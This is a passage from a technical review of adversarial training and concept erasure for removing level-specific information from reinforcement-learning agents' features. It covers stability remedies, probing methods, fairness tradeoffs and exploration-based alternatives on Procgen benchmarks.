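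A policy that becomes less random can also upset the balance between the policy loss and the adversarial penalty. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied PPO with continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Under their assumptions, the policy's gradient grows roughly like $1/\sigma$ as $\sigma$ shrinks. If $\sigma$ fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the gradient could become five times as large, and an adversarial penalty with a constant weight would have much less influence on the encoder. They did not test such a penalty, and their analysis does not cover Procgen's discrete actions.

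### Remedies and their costs

Most methods for stabilising adversarial training come from work on images:

| Remedy | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the penalty gradually | The encoder can learn level-specific features before the penalty takes effect | Image classifiers; DARL uses it in agents |
| More discriminator steps | More computation per encoder update | GANs; WAPPO uses it in agents |
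| Slower encoder updates | Slower learning of the task, because the policy uses the same encoder | GANs, with mixed results |
| Weight clipping | Distorts the distance estimate and does not guarantee convergence | GANs; WAPPO uses it in agents |
| Gradient penalty centred on zero | An extra derivative and one more setting to tune | Proofs and experiments with GANs |
| Higher-order numerical solver | Nearly twice the time per update | Image and text classifiers |

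WAPPO and DARL show that agents can learn with some of these remedies in place, but not how much each remedy contributes. If Igl and colleagues are right about old features, an encoder that starts out using background colour may keep traces of it after a gradually raised penalty reaches full strength. Slower encoder updates give the two networks different learning rates, which did not help when Mescheder and colleagues tried it in the one-point GAN.

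A gradient penalty centred on zero works better there. It adds $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}y^2$ to the Wasserstein critic's loss, which pulls the slope $y$ back to zero. With $\gamma = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, simultaneous steps in the game $xy$ reduce the distance from the solution to less than 1% of its initial value after 100 steps. The more common penalty for Wasserstein GANs pulls the slope towards 1, so the critic keeps changing the features even when the domains already match. This penalty does not converge in the one-point GAN, although it has worked well in practice.

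Mescheder and colleagues proved that the zero-centred penalty makes GAN training converge if it starts close enough to a solution. They also used the penalty to train a generator on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where a generator trained without it soon produced too little variety. The proof assumes that the distribution of real data is fixed, but an agent's data changes as its policy changes. Roy and Konidaris kept weight clipping so that they could test their confusion loss without other changes, and suggested gradient penalties for future work. They compared the Adam and RMSProp optimisers and found a negligible difference.

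#### Better numerical solvers

Gradient descent follows a curved path in straight steps, so each step on a circle ends slightly outside it. *Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) treats the encoder, label predictor and discriminator as players in a game and replaces gradient descent with Runge-Kutta methods, which follow curves more closely. The second-order version takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, then returns to the starting point and moves along the average of the old and new gradients. In the game $xy$ with step size $h = 0.1$, the distance from the equilibrium grows by only 0.1% over 100 steps, compared with 64% for gradient descent. The method still doesn't converge, because nothing in this game pulls the players towards the equilibrium.

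When there is such a pull, gradient descent can converge, but only with a small enough learning rate. Near a solution, let $a < 0$ be the rate at which the pull shrinks the distance and $b$ the speed of rotation. If the rotation is stronger than the pull, the learning rate $\eta$ must satisfy

$$\eta < \frac{-2a}{b^2-a^2}.$$

One example in the paper has $a = -3$ and $b \approx 99$, which limits $\eta$ to about 0.0006 for gradient descent. (The paper gives 0.0062, which does not match its own formula.) The second-order Runge-Kutta method also has a limit in this example, about 0.0067, which is eleven times as high. Acuna and colleagues conclude that Runge-Kutta methods have no such limit, but their analysis ignores higher powers of $\eta$.

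In the experiments, compared with gradient descent with momentum, the second-order method raised accuracy from 93.2% to 95.3% when transferring between two sets of handwritten digits, and from 71.7% to 73.8% when transferring from computer-generated images to photographs. With a stronger adversarial method, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.4% in about a third as many updates. Each update took 88% longer, but training time would still be shorter.

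The comparison with digits used target labels, which a real application would not have, to choose the settings. Adam, a standard choice for PPO on Procgen, was the least stable optimiser in that comparison. Acuna and colleagues did not train any agents. In PPO, the second gradient could use the same batch as the first, so the method would need more computation but no extra frames. The method would not prevent the data from shifting between batches.

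### Two agents without domain labels

Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the discriminator with a second agent. Each agent has its own encoder $\psi$ and policy $\pi$. Agent 1 passes its frames $s$ through both encoders and measures how much the choice of encoder changes each policy's action probabilities:

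$$D_{\text{own}} = \text{KL}\left(\pi_1(\psi_1(s))\,\|\,\pi_1(\psi_2(s))\right), \qquad D_{\text{other}} = \text{KL}\left(\pi_2(\psi_2(s))\,\|\,\pi_2(\psi_1(s))\right).$$

It then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \alpha\,(D_{\text{own}} - D_{\text{other}}),$$

with $\alpha = 1$. Agent 1 therefore learns to act in the same way on either encoder's features, while it adjusts both encoders to make agent 2's actions differ. Agent 2's policy stays frozen during this update, and then the agents swap roles. The hope is that the encoders will differ in irrelevant details, such as background colour, and that both policies will learn to ignore them.

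Xie and Zhang trained on 500 levels of eight Procgen games in hard mode, for 50 million steps with three seeds. The table gives the return averaged over the full distribution of levels and over all of training.

| Game | PPO | DAAC | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 0.49 | 1.19 | 7.90 | 8.12 |
| BossFight | 6.20 | 4.66 | 7.96 | 7.97 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.16 | 1.85 | 2.77 | 2.73 |
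| Chaser | 2.63 | 1.96 | 4.22 | 4.27 |
| Climber | 3.23 | 3.30 | 4.47 | 4.52 |
| CoinRun | 4.59 | 6.74 | 6.71 | 6.80 |
| Dodgeball | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| FruitBot | 1.04 | −0.86 | 8.03 | 8.05 |
| Average | 2.87 | 2.53 | 5.45 | 5.51 |

The agents' gains are large but uneven. BigFish and FruitBot account for 70% of agent 1's gain over PPO, while CaveFlyer and Dodgeball show no improvement. Because scores are averaged over all of training, faster learning also raises them, and the method raised training scores as well as test scores. If each agent collected its own 50 million steps, as the description suggests, the pair used twice as much experience as the PPO baseline. A fairer control would train two agents with the same total experience and only the $D_{\text{own}}$ term, to show whether the adversarial part helps.

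It is also unclear whether the method hides the level, because Xie and Zhang do not test whether the features still identify it. If both encoders represent the background in the same way, $D_{\text{own}}$ and $D_{\text{other}}$ are zero, and the extra loss does not push either agent to ignore the background. The agents are still playing a minimax game, and $D_{\text{other}}$ has no upper limit, so replacing the discriminator does not rule out circling.

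## What information remains in the features

Even when adversarial training is stable, the features may still identify the level. A discriminator at chance shows only that one network, at that point in training, cannot identify the level from them. A stronger claim is that no classifier of a certain kind, such as a linear one, can do so. The strongest claim is that $I(Z;L)$ is zero, so that no classifier can beat guessing. A discriminator can be at chance even when the features identify the level perfectly. For example, if the features encode a background colour that is constant within each level and unique to it, the colour reveals the level but does not help IDAAC's order discriminator.

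### Testing frozen features with new classifiers

To test how much level information remains after training, researchers usually freeze the encoder, run the final policy on the training levels, and store each feature vector with the level it came from. They then train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the level from the features. Because the encoder no longer changes, the probe can train until it stops improving. Researchers need to train several probes of increasing size, since a linear probe can miss information that a network with three hidden layers detects.

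Researchers should test the probe on new episodes from the same levels it was trained on. If they split the frames at random instead, many test frames would be nearly identical to training frames, and the probe could score well by memorising the training labels.

A probe's loss gives a lower bound on the level information. Let $p(l|z)$ be the true probability of level $l$ given features $z$, and $q(l|z)$ the probe's estimate. The probe's expected cross-entropy is

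$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln q(L|Z)] = H(L|Z) + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\left(p(\cdot|Z)\,\|\,q(\cdot|Z)\right)\right] \ge H(L|Z),$$

where $H(L|Z)$ is the uncertainty about the level that remains once the features are known. The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative. Since $I(Z;L) = H(L) - H(L|Z)$,

$$I(Z;L) \ \ge\ H(L) - \mathbb{E}[-\ln q(L|Z)].$$

With 200 equally likely levels, $H(L)$ is $\ln 200 = 5.30$ nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. A probe with a held-out loss of 5.00 nats shows that, apart from sampling error, the features retain at least 0.30 nats of information about the level. It gives the correct level a probability of about 0.67% in a typical frame, compared with 0.5% for guessing, so its accuracy may look like chance. A loss of 5.30 or more is inconclusive. An overconfident probe can have a loss that high and still identify the right level far more often than chance,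 so accuracy is worth reporting too. If the agent spends more time in some levels than others, the entropy of the actual level frequencies replaces 5.30.

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) use the same relation in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* to explain how adversarial training can fail. If the discriminator is not optimal, the features appear to contain less information about the training level or domain than they do.

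### Race, gender and age in tweets

In the classic demonstration, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to classify tweets, using gradient reversal to hide the author's race, gender or age. The networks predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The race labels were inferred from the author's location and dialect. Each dataset had about 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 evaluation tweets, balanced so that guessing gave 50% accuracy.

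After training, they froze the encoder and trained a probe with the same architecture as the discriminator, on the same tweets.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Probe accuracy without reversal (%) | Probe accuracy with reversal (%) | Probe's lead over the discriminator (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 5.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 9.2 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 8.0 |
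| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 6.9 |

The discriminator was close to chance in every case, but the probe was not. (The paper's text gives 49.0% for the discriminator in the first row, but a lead of 5.0 points implies 51.0%.) If a probe is right 56.0% of the time and assigns that confidence to its prediction for every tweet, the bound guarantees at least 0.010 bits of information about race, compared with 0.062 bits at 64.5%, so gradient reversal removed most of what this probe could find in the sentiment task. It made little difference for gender and age.

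Overfitting doesn't explain the gap, because the encoder and discriminator didn't fully remove the information even from the tweets they were trained on. Probes trained on 90% of those tweets were right 58.1% to 64.3% of the time on the other 10%. On 166,000 new tweets from the sentiment task, the probe was right 59.7% of the time, more often than before.

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the discriminator by giving it up to 8,000 hidden units, raising the reversal strength to 5, and training several discriminators at once. Five discriminators lowered the probe's accuracy for race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%. No setting worked best in every task, and none removed all the demographic information. At a strength of 5 the sentiment classifier never got above chance, and with ten discriminators it could not be trained. Periodically resetting the discriminator's weights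 gave no improvement. When race and sentiment were correlated in the training data, larger discriminators raised the probe's accuracy from 60.6% to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

Part of the remaining signal probably came from rare words. Tweets whose race label the probes consistently got right contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes disagreed, and the encoder may have had too few examples of those words to learn to hide them. Similarly, an object that appears in only a few training levels could remain detectable in a game agent's features despite the penalty.

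### Newer evidence and the gap for agents

Recent work found the same problem in language models. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested earlier removal methods, including an adversarial one, on a fine-tuned language model. Even after the best of these methods, nonlinear probes recovered race or gender 12 to 14 percentage points more often than chance on three datasets. Their own method, which has no discriminator, reduced the probes' accuracy to near chance.

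No published study seems to have probed agents trained with an adversarial penalty for level identity, although probes of some robot policies identify the domain almost perfectly. The closest evidence comes from Garcin and colleagues, who estimated level information in Procgen agents trained without an adversarial penalty. A PPO agent's shared encoder kept 65% of the level information in its observations. When the policy and value networks had separate encoders, the policy encoder kept 52% and the value encoder kept 88%.

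This supports the view that value gradients bring level information into a shared encoder. It gives less support to advantage prediction, the other half of DAAC. Adding advantage prediction to the PPO agent with separate encoders left the policy's share at 53%, though adding it to PPG lowered the share from 76% to 63%. PPG also performed better than PPO despite keeping more level information, so keeping less does not guarantee a better agent.

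These percentages are rough. Garcin and colleagues used 4,096 frames for each estimate, or about 20 per level if there were 200 levels, and compared each frame with its three nearest neighbours. The estimator sometimes understates the information in the raw images, which inflates the share the encoder appears to keep. Unlike a probe's held-out loss, the estimator doesn't give a lower bound on the information.

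Probing is practical for agents. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) froze the encoders of PPO and SAC agents and trained probes to predict the positions of the puzzle pieces. Agents whose probes were more accurate needed fewer steps to reach 80% success, with a correlation of −0.81. Probing for the task state as well as the level would also show whether a penalty removed useful information.

### How information gets past the penalty

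The simplest route is a weak discriminator, because the encoder has to defeat only that network during training.

A difference between levels can also be too small for the discriminator to learn quickly. Suppose an encoder outputs three features. Two describe the state and have a standard deviation of 1. The third averages 0.01 in one level and −0.01 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.001 within each level. A probe that checks the sign of the third feature is almost always right. But a discriminator needs a very large weight on this feature before its predictions move far from 50%, and the Wasserstein distance between the levels is only about 0.02. The policy network can later amplify the feature.

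The penalty's effect also depends on which layer it is applied to. If the policy network receives only the penalised features, its later layers cannot contain more level information than those features do. But they can make that information easier to decode, so a linear probe may fail on the encoder's output and succeed one layer later. If another connection bypasses the penalised layer and passes earlier features to the policy, the penalty doesn't limit the level information the policy receives. Earlier layers also keep level information that further training could bring back into the penalised features.

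An agent with memory can combine weak clues about the level from many frames. If a probe identifies one of two levels from single frames with 56% accuracy and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 frames is correct about 89% of the time. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the real gain would be smaller.

The features may also reveal the level only across several frames, as in the mazes with hidden walls. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two random bits that also applies to agents with memory. If the feature in the first frame is a fair coin toss, the encoder can repeat it in the second frame in level 1 and flip it in level 2. Each feature alone is then a fair coin toss in both levels, but comparing the two identifies the level with certainty.

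If an agent has a recurrent memory, the probe has to take that memory as input. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained probes on an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and some of them predicted the agent's future actions from its entire recurrent state. The same kind of probe could test whether the memory identifies the training level.

### Why plots of the features cannot settle it

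Papers on agents often support claims of invariance with two-dimensional plots. Roy and Konidaris reduced WAPPO's features with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variance, and plotted smoothed densities of the result. In the example with three features, PCA would keep the two state features and drop the one that identifies the level. The two levels would then overlap in the plot if the agent visited the same states in both.

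Li and colleagues plotted one episode of 500 observations from each environment with t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. They took the overlap between backgrounds as confirmation that DARL removes irrelevant features. But distances between the points in the example depend almost entirely on the two state features, so t-SNE would probably mix the levels there too.

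Separate clusters are also ambiguous because they may come from differences in behaviour rather than appearance. Probes have the same problem, so researchers should test them on the same states rendered with each background.

### Removing information without a discriminator

Moyer and colleagues replace the discriminator with a decoder, which reconstructs the observation $X$ from the features and the level label. Because the features depend on the level only through the observation, $I(Z;L) = I(Z;X) - I(Z;X|L)$. With $r$ as the decoder's estimated probability, this gives

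$$I(Z;L) \ \le\ I(Z;X) - H(X|L) + \mathbb{E}[-\ln r(X|Z,L)].$$

To reduce the right-hand side of the bound, the encoder has to compress the observation but keep what the decoder can't get from the label. Encoding the background again would increase $I(Z;X)$ without improving the reconstruction. A poor decoder makes the bound looser but still valid, whereas a poor discriminator can make the features appear to contain less information about the label than they do. In practice, the method only approximates $I(Z;X)$, and $H(X|L)$ is unknown for images. Training can therefore lower the bound, but the result doesn't establish how much information about the label remains.

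One study compared its own method with an adversarial one on 45,222 census records, with gender as the attribute to hide. Always guessing the more common gender was right 67.5% of the time. A new probe predicted gender with 88.8% accuracy from the adversarial method's features and 77.6% from those of the study's own method, while accuracy on the main task was similar. The study's method left less information about gender, but still left a considerable amount. The researchers also could not reproduce the much better result reported in the adversarial method's original paper.

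Linear concept erasure has a firmer but narrower guarantee. *LEACE* (2023) derives a formula that changes the features as little as possible while making their average the same for every label. On the data used to fit the formula, no linear predictor can then do better than a constant guess under any convex loss. He and colleagues point out that finding a linear probe at chance on those data is therefore no evidence of success. New data can still contain a linear signal, and a nonlinear probe may find the label even in the original data. For example, if a feature is always 0 in one level and is −1 or 1 with equal probability in another, both averages are 0, but the feature's absolute value identifies the level.

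Linear erasure can also remove more dimensions when there are more labels. For DARL's four backgrounds, it removes at most three of the 50 feature dimensions. For 200 levels, the averages could easily differ in all 50 dimensions, and then the only linear map that makes them equal maps every frame to the same vector. A variant that subtracts each label's own average avoids this, but it needs every frame's label, so it cannot handle a new level.

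He and colleagues also show that erasure can look complete overall but fail within groups. In their chest X-rays, 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung. After linear erasure, a classifier given only the features predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was still detectable from the features. This suggests probing an agent's features for the level separately within each group of frames that call for the same action.

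Akbari and colleagues target nonlinear dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. For $n$ samples, its estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{tr}(K_Z H K_L H),$$

where $K_Z$ contains the similarity of every pair of feature vectors, $K_L$ does the same for their labels, and $H$ subtracts the averages. With suitable similarity functions, the true value is zero exactly when features and labels are independent. A small estimate from finite data does not prove independence, which is why they still tested with probes. Removal also had a cost that depended on the starting features. With one larger language model, the features lost little accuracy on the main task, while with older models the loss was greater.

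Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, combine this criterion with a decoder like Moyer and colleagues'. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the features are independent of the label, the features keep as much other information as possible. In one language model, when gender could be predicted from the features at close to chance accuracy, a person's profession could still be predicted with 74% accuracy, compared with 56% and 61% for the two versions of Akbari and colleagues' method. Training may not meet these conditions, though, and the proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the label, which is false for Procgen levels with different layouts.

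## When the best action depends on the level

If levels have different layouts, a feature that encodes where the walls are also contains information about which level the agent is in, so removing all level information would remove some of what the agent needs. How much this reduces performance depends on how the best actions vary across levels and on whether the agent has to work out during an episode what kind of level it is in.

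### The case for removal

Garcin and colleagues give the most explicit argument for removing level information. Let $|L|$ be the number of training levels, $Z$ the features from the policy's encoder, and $D$ a constant such that values always lie between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. Their theorem puts the gap between the average return on the training levels and the average return over all levels at no more than

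$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z;L)},$$

with $I(Z;L)$ in nats. In a game with returns of up to 10, $D$ is 20. With 200 training levels and 1 nat of level information, the limit is $\sqrt{4} = 2$ points of return. Features that identify the level perfectly contain 5.3 nats, which raises the limit to 4.6 points. For comparison, PPO scored 9.1 on training levels of Maze and 5.6 on new ones in the results that Zisselman and colleagues compiled, a gap of 3.5.

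An agent can have a small generalization gap and still perform badly. For example, if an encoder outputs the same vector for every frame, its output contains no level information, and the policy does equally badly on every level.

The theorem also has a weak step. It builds on a result by Bertran and colleagues that uses the information between the *set* of training levels and the learned policy, meaning how much one could infer about which levels the agent trained on by inspecting the policy. Garcin and colleagues replace this with the information that features carry about which level the agent is currently in, and the two quantities can differ. In the jumping game, an encoder could memorise six jumping points and output the same "jump now" feature at each. If that feature appears once per episode and the episodes are equally long, $I(Z;L)$ is zero and the formula bounds the gap at zero,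 yet the agent would still fail on a seventh obstacle. The formula is therefore better treated as a reason to be suspicious of level information than as a guarantee that an agent without it will generalise.

### Level information that a good policy needs

Garcin and colleagues also prove that $I(Z;L)$ cannot reach zero if observations reveal something about the level and some feature value is more common in one level than overall. The result follows almost directly from the definition of independence, but it applies even to the best possible features.

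Their example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. A level fixes the specifications, number and order of the parts, and the episode ends early if the agent accepts a defective part. The most compact features that still allow perfect play have two values, one for "accept" and one for "reject". If 10% of parts are defective in one level and 30% in another, "reject" is three times as common in the second. If the two levels are equally common, even these minimal features carry about 0.05 bits of information about the level.

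An overfitted encoder carries far more information. It might learn that three objects on the line indicate level 1, and that the triangle is always defective in level 1. A discriminator would detect both kinds of information, and the encoder gets the same reward for hiding either.

The value network needs different features. If the agent always decides correctly, the value of a state depends only on how many parts are left, much as values in Ninja depend on the length of the level. The most compact features for predicting value encode only the number of remaining parts, not whether the current part is defective. A policy that received only this number could do no better than reject everything, which keeps the episode going. In this example, no encoder can be the most compact for both networks.

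### Measurements on Procgen

Garcin and colleagues' measurements of PPO fit this account. With separate encoders, level information was 20% lower in the policy's features and 35% higher in the value network's than with shared features. The pattern is less clear in other algorithms. The policy encoder's share of the available level information rose from 70% to 76% in PPG after the encoders were separated, and barely changed in Moon and colleagues' method, a close relative of PPG.

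They then added extra losses to the policy's encoder. One was MICo, which makes distances between features reflect differences in value. Another trained the features to predict the game's dynamics. The table shows what percentage of the level information in the observations the policy's encoder kept, with standard errors of 2 to 3 points.

| Extra loss | PPO | PPG | Moon and colleagues' method | Effect on scores |
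|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 76 | 76 | |
| MICo | 85 | 86 | 74 | Generally lower |
| Dynamics prediction | 61 | 71 | 70 | Higher, except with PPO |
| Advantage prediction | 53 | 63 | Not tested | No noticeable change |
| Data augmentation | 54 | 75 | 77 | Higher with all three |

These results only partly support removing level information. MICo greatly increased it in PPO and PPG, and performance got worse. Dynamics prediction helped in the two algorithms where it reduced level information, but not in PPO, where level information increased. However, advantage prediction in PPG produced the largest reduction in the table without a noticeable gain in performance, and data augmentation improved every algorithm while barely changing level information.

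Garcin and colleagues conclude that the policy benefits from features that hold across levels, whatever those features describe. Their experiments with PPG support this. Extra value training on the policy's encoder increased its level information, but scores rose only when that training used large, varied batches. None of the losses they applied to the policy's encoder was an adversarial penalty, so their results show that level information and scores sometimes move together, but not what happens to scores when a discriminator reduces that information.

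### The price of identical features

The cost of complete removal is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that "left" is the best action in 80% of the states the agent visits in level A and in 20% of those it visits in level B, and that "right" is best in the rest. If the features have the same distribution in both levels, any policy that acts on them chooses "left" equally often in both. Call this share $q$. In level A, the policy must be wrong at least as often as $q$ differs from 0.8, and in level B at least as often as it differs from 0.2:

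$$e_A + e_B \ \ge\ |0.8-q| + |q-0.2| \ \ge\ 0.6.$$

The average error is therefore at least 30%, regardless of network size or training time. An encoder that recognises the level could reach this limit by sending every state in A to the right feature and 60% of the states in B to the wrong one. The policy would then play perfectly in A, and the discriminator would do no better than chance.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the general form of this inequality in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. They study fairness, so they compare groups of people instead of levels. If a predictor outputs "yes" equally often in two groups, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates of "yes". At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half that difference.

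A perfect policy in the example needs features that distinguish "left" states from "right" states. A discriminator that answers "A" for "left" states and "B" for "right" states is correct 80% of the time, and the features carry at least 0.28 bits of information about the level. If an optimal discriminator did no better than chance, the agent could not be playing well in both levels.

Zhao and colleagues give a bound that also covers partly aligned features. It applies to classifiers with two classes that use the same rule on the features of both domains. Let $d_{\text{JS}}$ be the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measured in bits, let $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ be the correct labels in the source and target, and let $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ be the features. If $d_{\text{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T) \ge d_{\text{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T)$, then

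$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ \ge\ \tfrac12\left(d_{\text{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{\text{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T)\right)^2.$$

With identical features and the 80/20 split, $d_{\text{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T)$ is 0.53, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.14. This bound is weaker than the 0.6 from the direct argument, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't the tightest. They also show that it still holds if each domain has its own encoder.

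In experiments on four transfers between sets of digit images, a classifier trained with gradient reversal became more accurate on the target set for about the first ten iterations, then gradually less accurate, while its training accuracy on the source kept rising. The digits occur in different proportions in each set, so the decline fits the theory, though wrongly matched images could cause a similar decline.

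An agent's error rate doesn't determine how much return it loses, because going left instead of right may waste one step or end the episode. The shares of 80% and 20% also depend on the policy, because they count visited states, and an agent that makes mistakes visits different ones. In practice, the penalty has a finite weight, so if wrong moves reduce the return a lot, the task loss will keep the levels distinguishable in the features and the discriminator's accuracy will stay above chance. The damage should be worst when the penalty is strong or when the task loss doesn't cover every domain.

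### Matched distributions, mismatched states

Alignment can fail even when the correct actions occur in the same proportions in both domains. In the pole-balancing task, suppose the pole leans left half the time in both the green and the brown domain. An encoder could output −1 for a left-leaning green pole and +1 for a right-leaning one, and do the reverse for brown poles. The features then have the same distribution in both domains, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance are both zero. But a policy trained on green poles would push the cart the wrong way for every brown one. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound is uninformative here because the proportions are equal.

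Roy and Konidaris trained on this kind of colour change without rewards in the target domain, and WAPPO still transferred well. A convolutional encoder that detects the lean of one pole from its edges will probably respond similarly to a pole of another colour, so the correct pairing may be easier to learn, even though the confusion loss doesn't require it. Their plots show target features spread at a similar density to the source features, but a mirrored encoder would produce the same plots. The rewards WAPPO earned in the target domain when it was tested there rule out that encoder.

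The more the domains differ, the less one can rely on the encoder to find the right pairs by itself. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (2019) reports that an earlier method with a domain confusion loss showed promise for small changes in camera viewpoint but failed for large ones. *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency* (2020) points out that adversarial training may also fail by mapping all the observations in one domain to a few in the other. To address this, its method learns which observations and which actions correspond, and requires the dynamics to match, so that corresponding actions in corresponding situations lead to corresponding situations.

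The dynamics check that Yoneda and colleagues use would also detect the mirrored encoder, because a push to the left would move the cart left in the real target domain but right in the mirrored features. A method that also learns to translate actions could allow the mirrored encoder, since balancing a pole is symmetric. This would be harmless as long as the method also reversed the policy's actions before applying them.

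### Uncertainty about a new level

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues raise a different objection in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021). They argue that even an agent that sees the full state is partly uncertain about a new level, because several explanations of the game fit the limited number of training levels.

They illustrate this with a robot that has to feed the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so it earns more reward there by using the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is the better plan in a new zoo, even though it was the worse plan in every training zoo.

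A small experiment with pictures of clothing shows the same thing. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses until it names the item correctly, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard agent learned one fixed answer per picture, so on a new picture it either succeeded at once or repeated the same mistake at every step. Two variants performed as well in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order of confidence.

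Suppose the agent should give one label a 90% chance and another 10%. If it guesses the likelier label first and switches to the other when that is wrong, it makes 0.1 wrong guesses on average. The best policy without memory picks labels in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities, here 75% and 25%, and makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average. An agent that always guesses the likelier label never finishes 10% of its episodes.

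Formally, Ghosh and colleagues treat each test episode as a draw from all the environments consistent with the training data, where the agent isn't told which environment was drawn. They call this an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). If their assumptions about the possible environments are right, the expected return in this process equals the expected test return. The best policy usually needs memory, because what happens early in an episode reveals which environment the agent is in. It may even choose actions, such as looking through windows, that are not optimal in any single candidate environment.

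They did not study adversarial penalties, but their argument clearly applies to them too. An agent that remembers its last guess was wrong has information about the current level, which it needs to do better. A discriminator attached to that memory would penalise this information just as it would a memorised background. $I(Z;L)$ rises both when an agent recognises a training level in order to replay its solution, which is harmful, and when it works out the properties of an unfamiliar level, which is useful. Even a penalty that successfully hides the training level doesn't teach the agent what to do when it is unsure.

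Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combination of all four. The combination keeps any action that at least one policy favours. On new levels, LEEP beat PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. In Maze with only 50 training levels, PPO's test return fell during training until it was below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP's did not.

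### Mazes, keys and exploration

Zisselman and colleagues apply this idea to the games where invariance has helped least. Their agent with memory memorised mazes even when the walls and goal were hidden. They conclude that invariance alone cannot solve such games, because the route through a maze necessarily identifies the maze.

The ordinary Maze game shows the agent the walls, so a single policy could solve every level. But features that contain the wall positions identify the level almost perfectly. A penalty on the encoder's output would push the encoder to find the route itself and pass on only the next move. A penalty on a later layer would let the layers before it use the wall positions to plan, so the choice of layer matters more here than in a game where only the background changes.

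Zisselman and colleagues propose an alternative called ExpGen. It trains ten networks to collect reward and one network with memory to explore. At each step, the exploring network's reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current image, reduced to low resolution, and one of its nearest neighbours among the earlier images in the episode. This teaches it to visit new places. At test time, if enough of the ten networks choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent explores for a random number of steps and then checks again.

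This works because exploration generalises unusually well. After training on 200 mazes, the exploring network's own score was 1.7% lower in new mazes, while an agent trained on the game's reward scored 38.8% lower. In Jumper, the drops were 8.5% and 27.5%. Exploration probably generalises better partly because a rule such as following the left-hand wall works in any maze, and there is no single best route to memorise.

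The table gives their test scores for seven of the 16 games, including a version of ExpGen whose ten networks are IDAAC agents.

| Game | PPO | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 23.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
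| Climber | 5.4 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Exploration clearly helps in Maze and Heist, and IDAAC is far ahead in BigFish and Plunder. The table is good evidence that exploration solves a problem IDAAC does not. Zisselman and colleagues say that some games suit exploration and others suit invariance, but the table is poor evidence that hiding information explains IDAAC's lead in the other games, because the discriminator accounts for at most about a tenth of its lead over PPO.

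ExpGen has its own drawbacks, since it trains eleven networks instead of one and assumes that a few exploratory steps are safe. Zisselman and colleagues note that a wrong action could be disastrous in some settings, and they suggest checking an action against estimated advantages before taking it.

Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to learning from demonstrations in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*. They hid part of the task's information from the demonstrator, who then had to explore to solve the task. Policies that imitated these demonstrations did better on unseen tasks than policies that imitated a fully informed expert, both in inserting pegs with a real robot and in Procgen games. In their analysis, the generalisation error grows with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ is the task information available to the demonstrator and $m$ is the number of demonstrated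 tasks. The formula resembles the one for level information, but their method changes the behaviour the agent learns from rather than the agent's features.

### Narrower penalties

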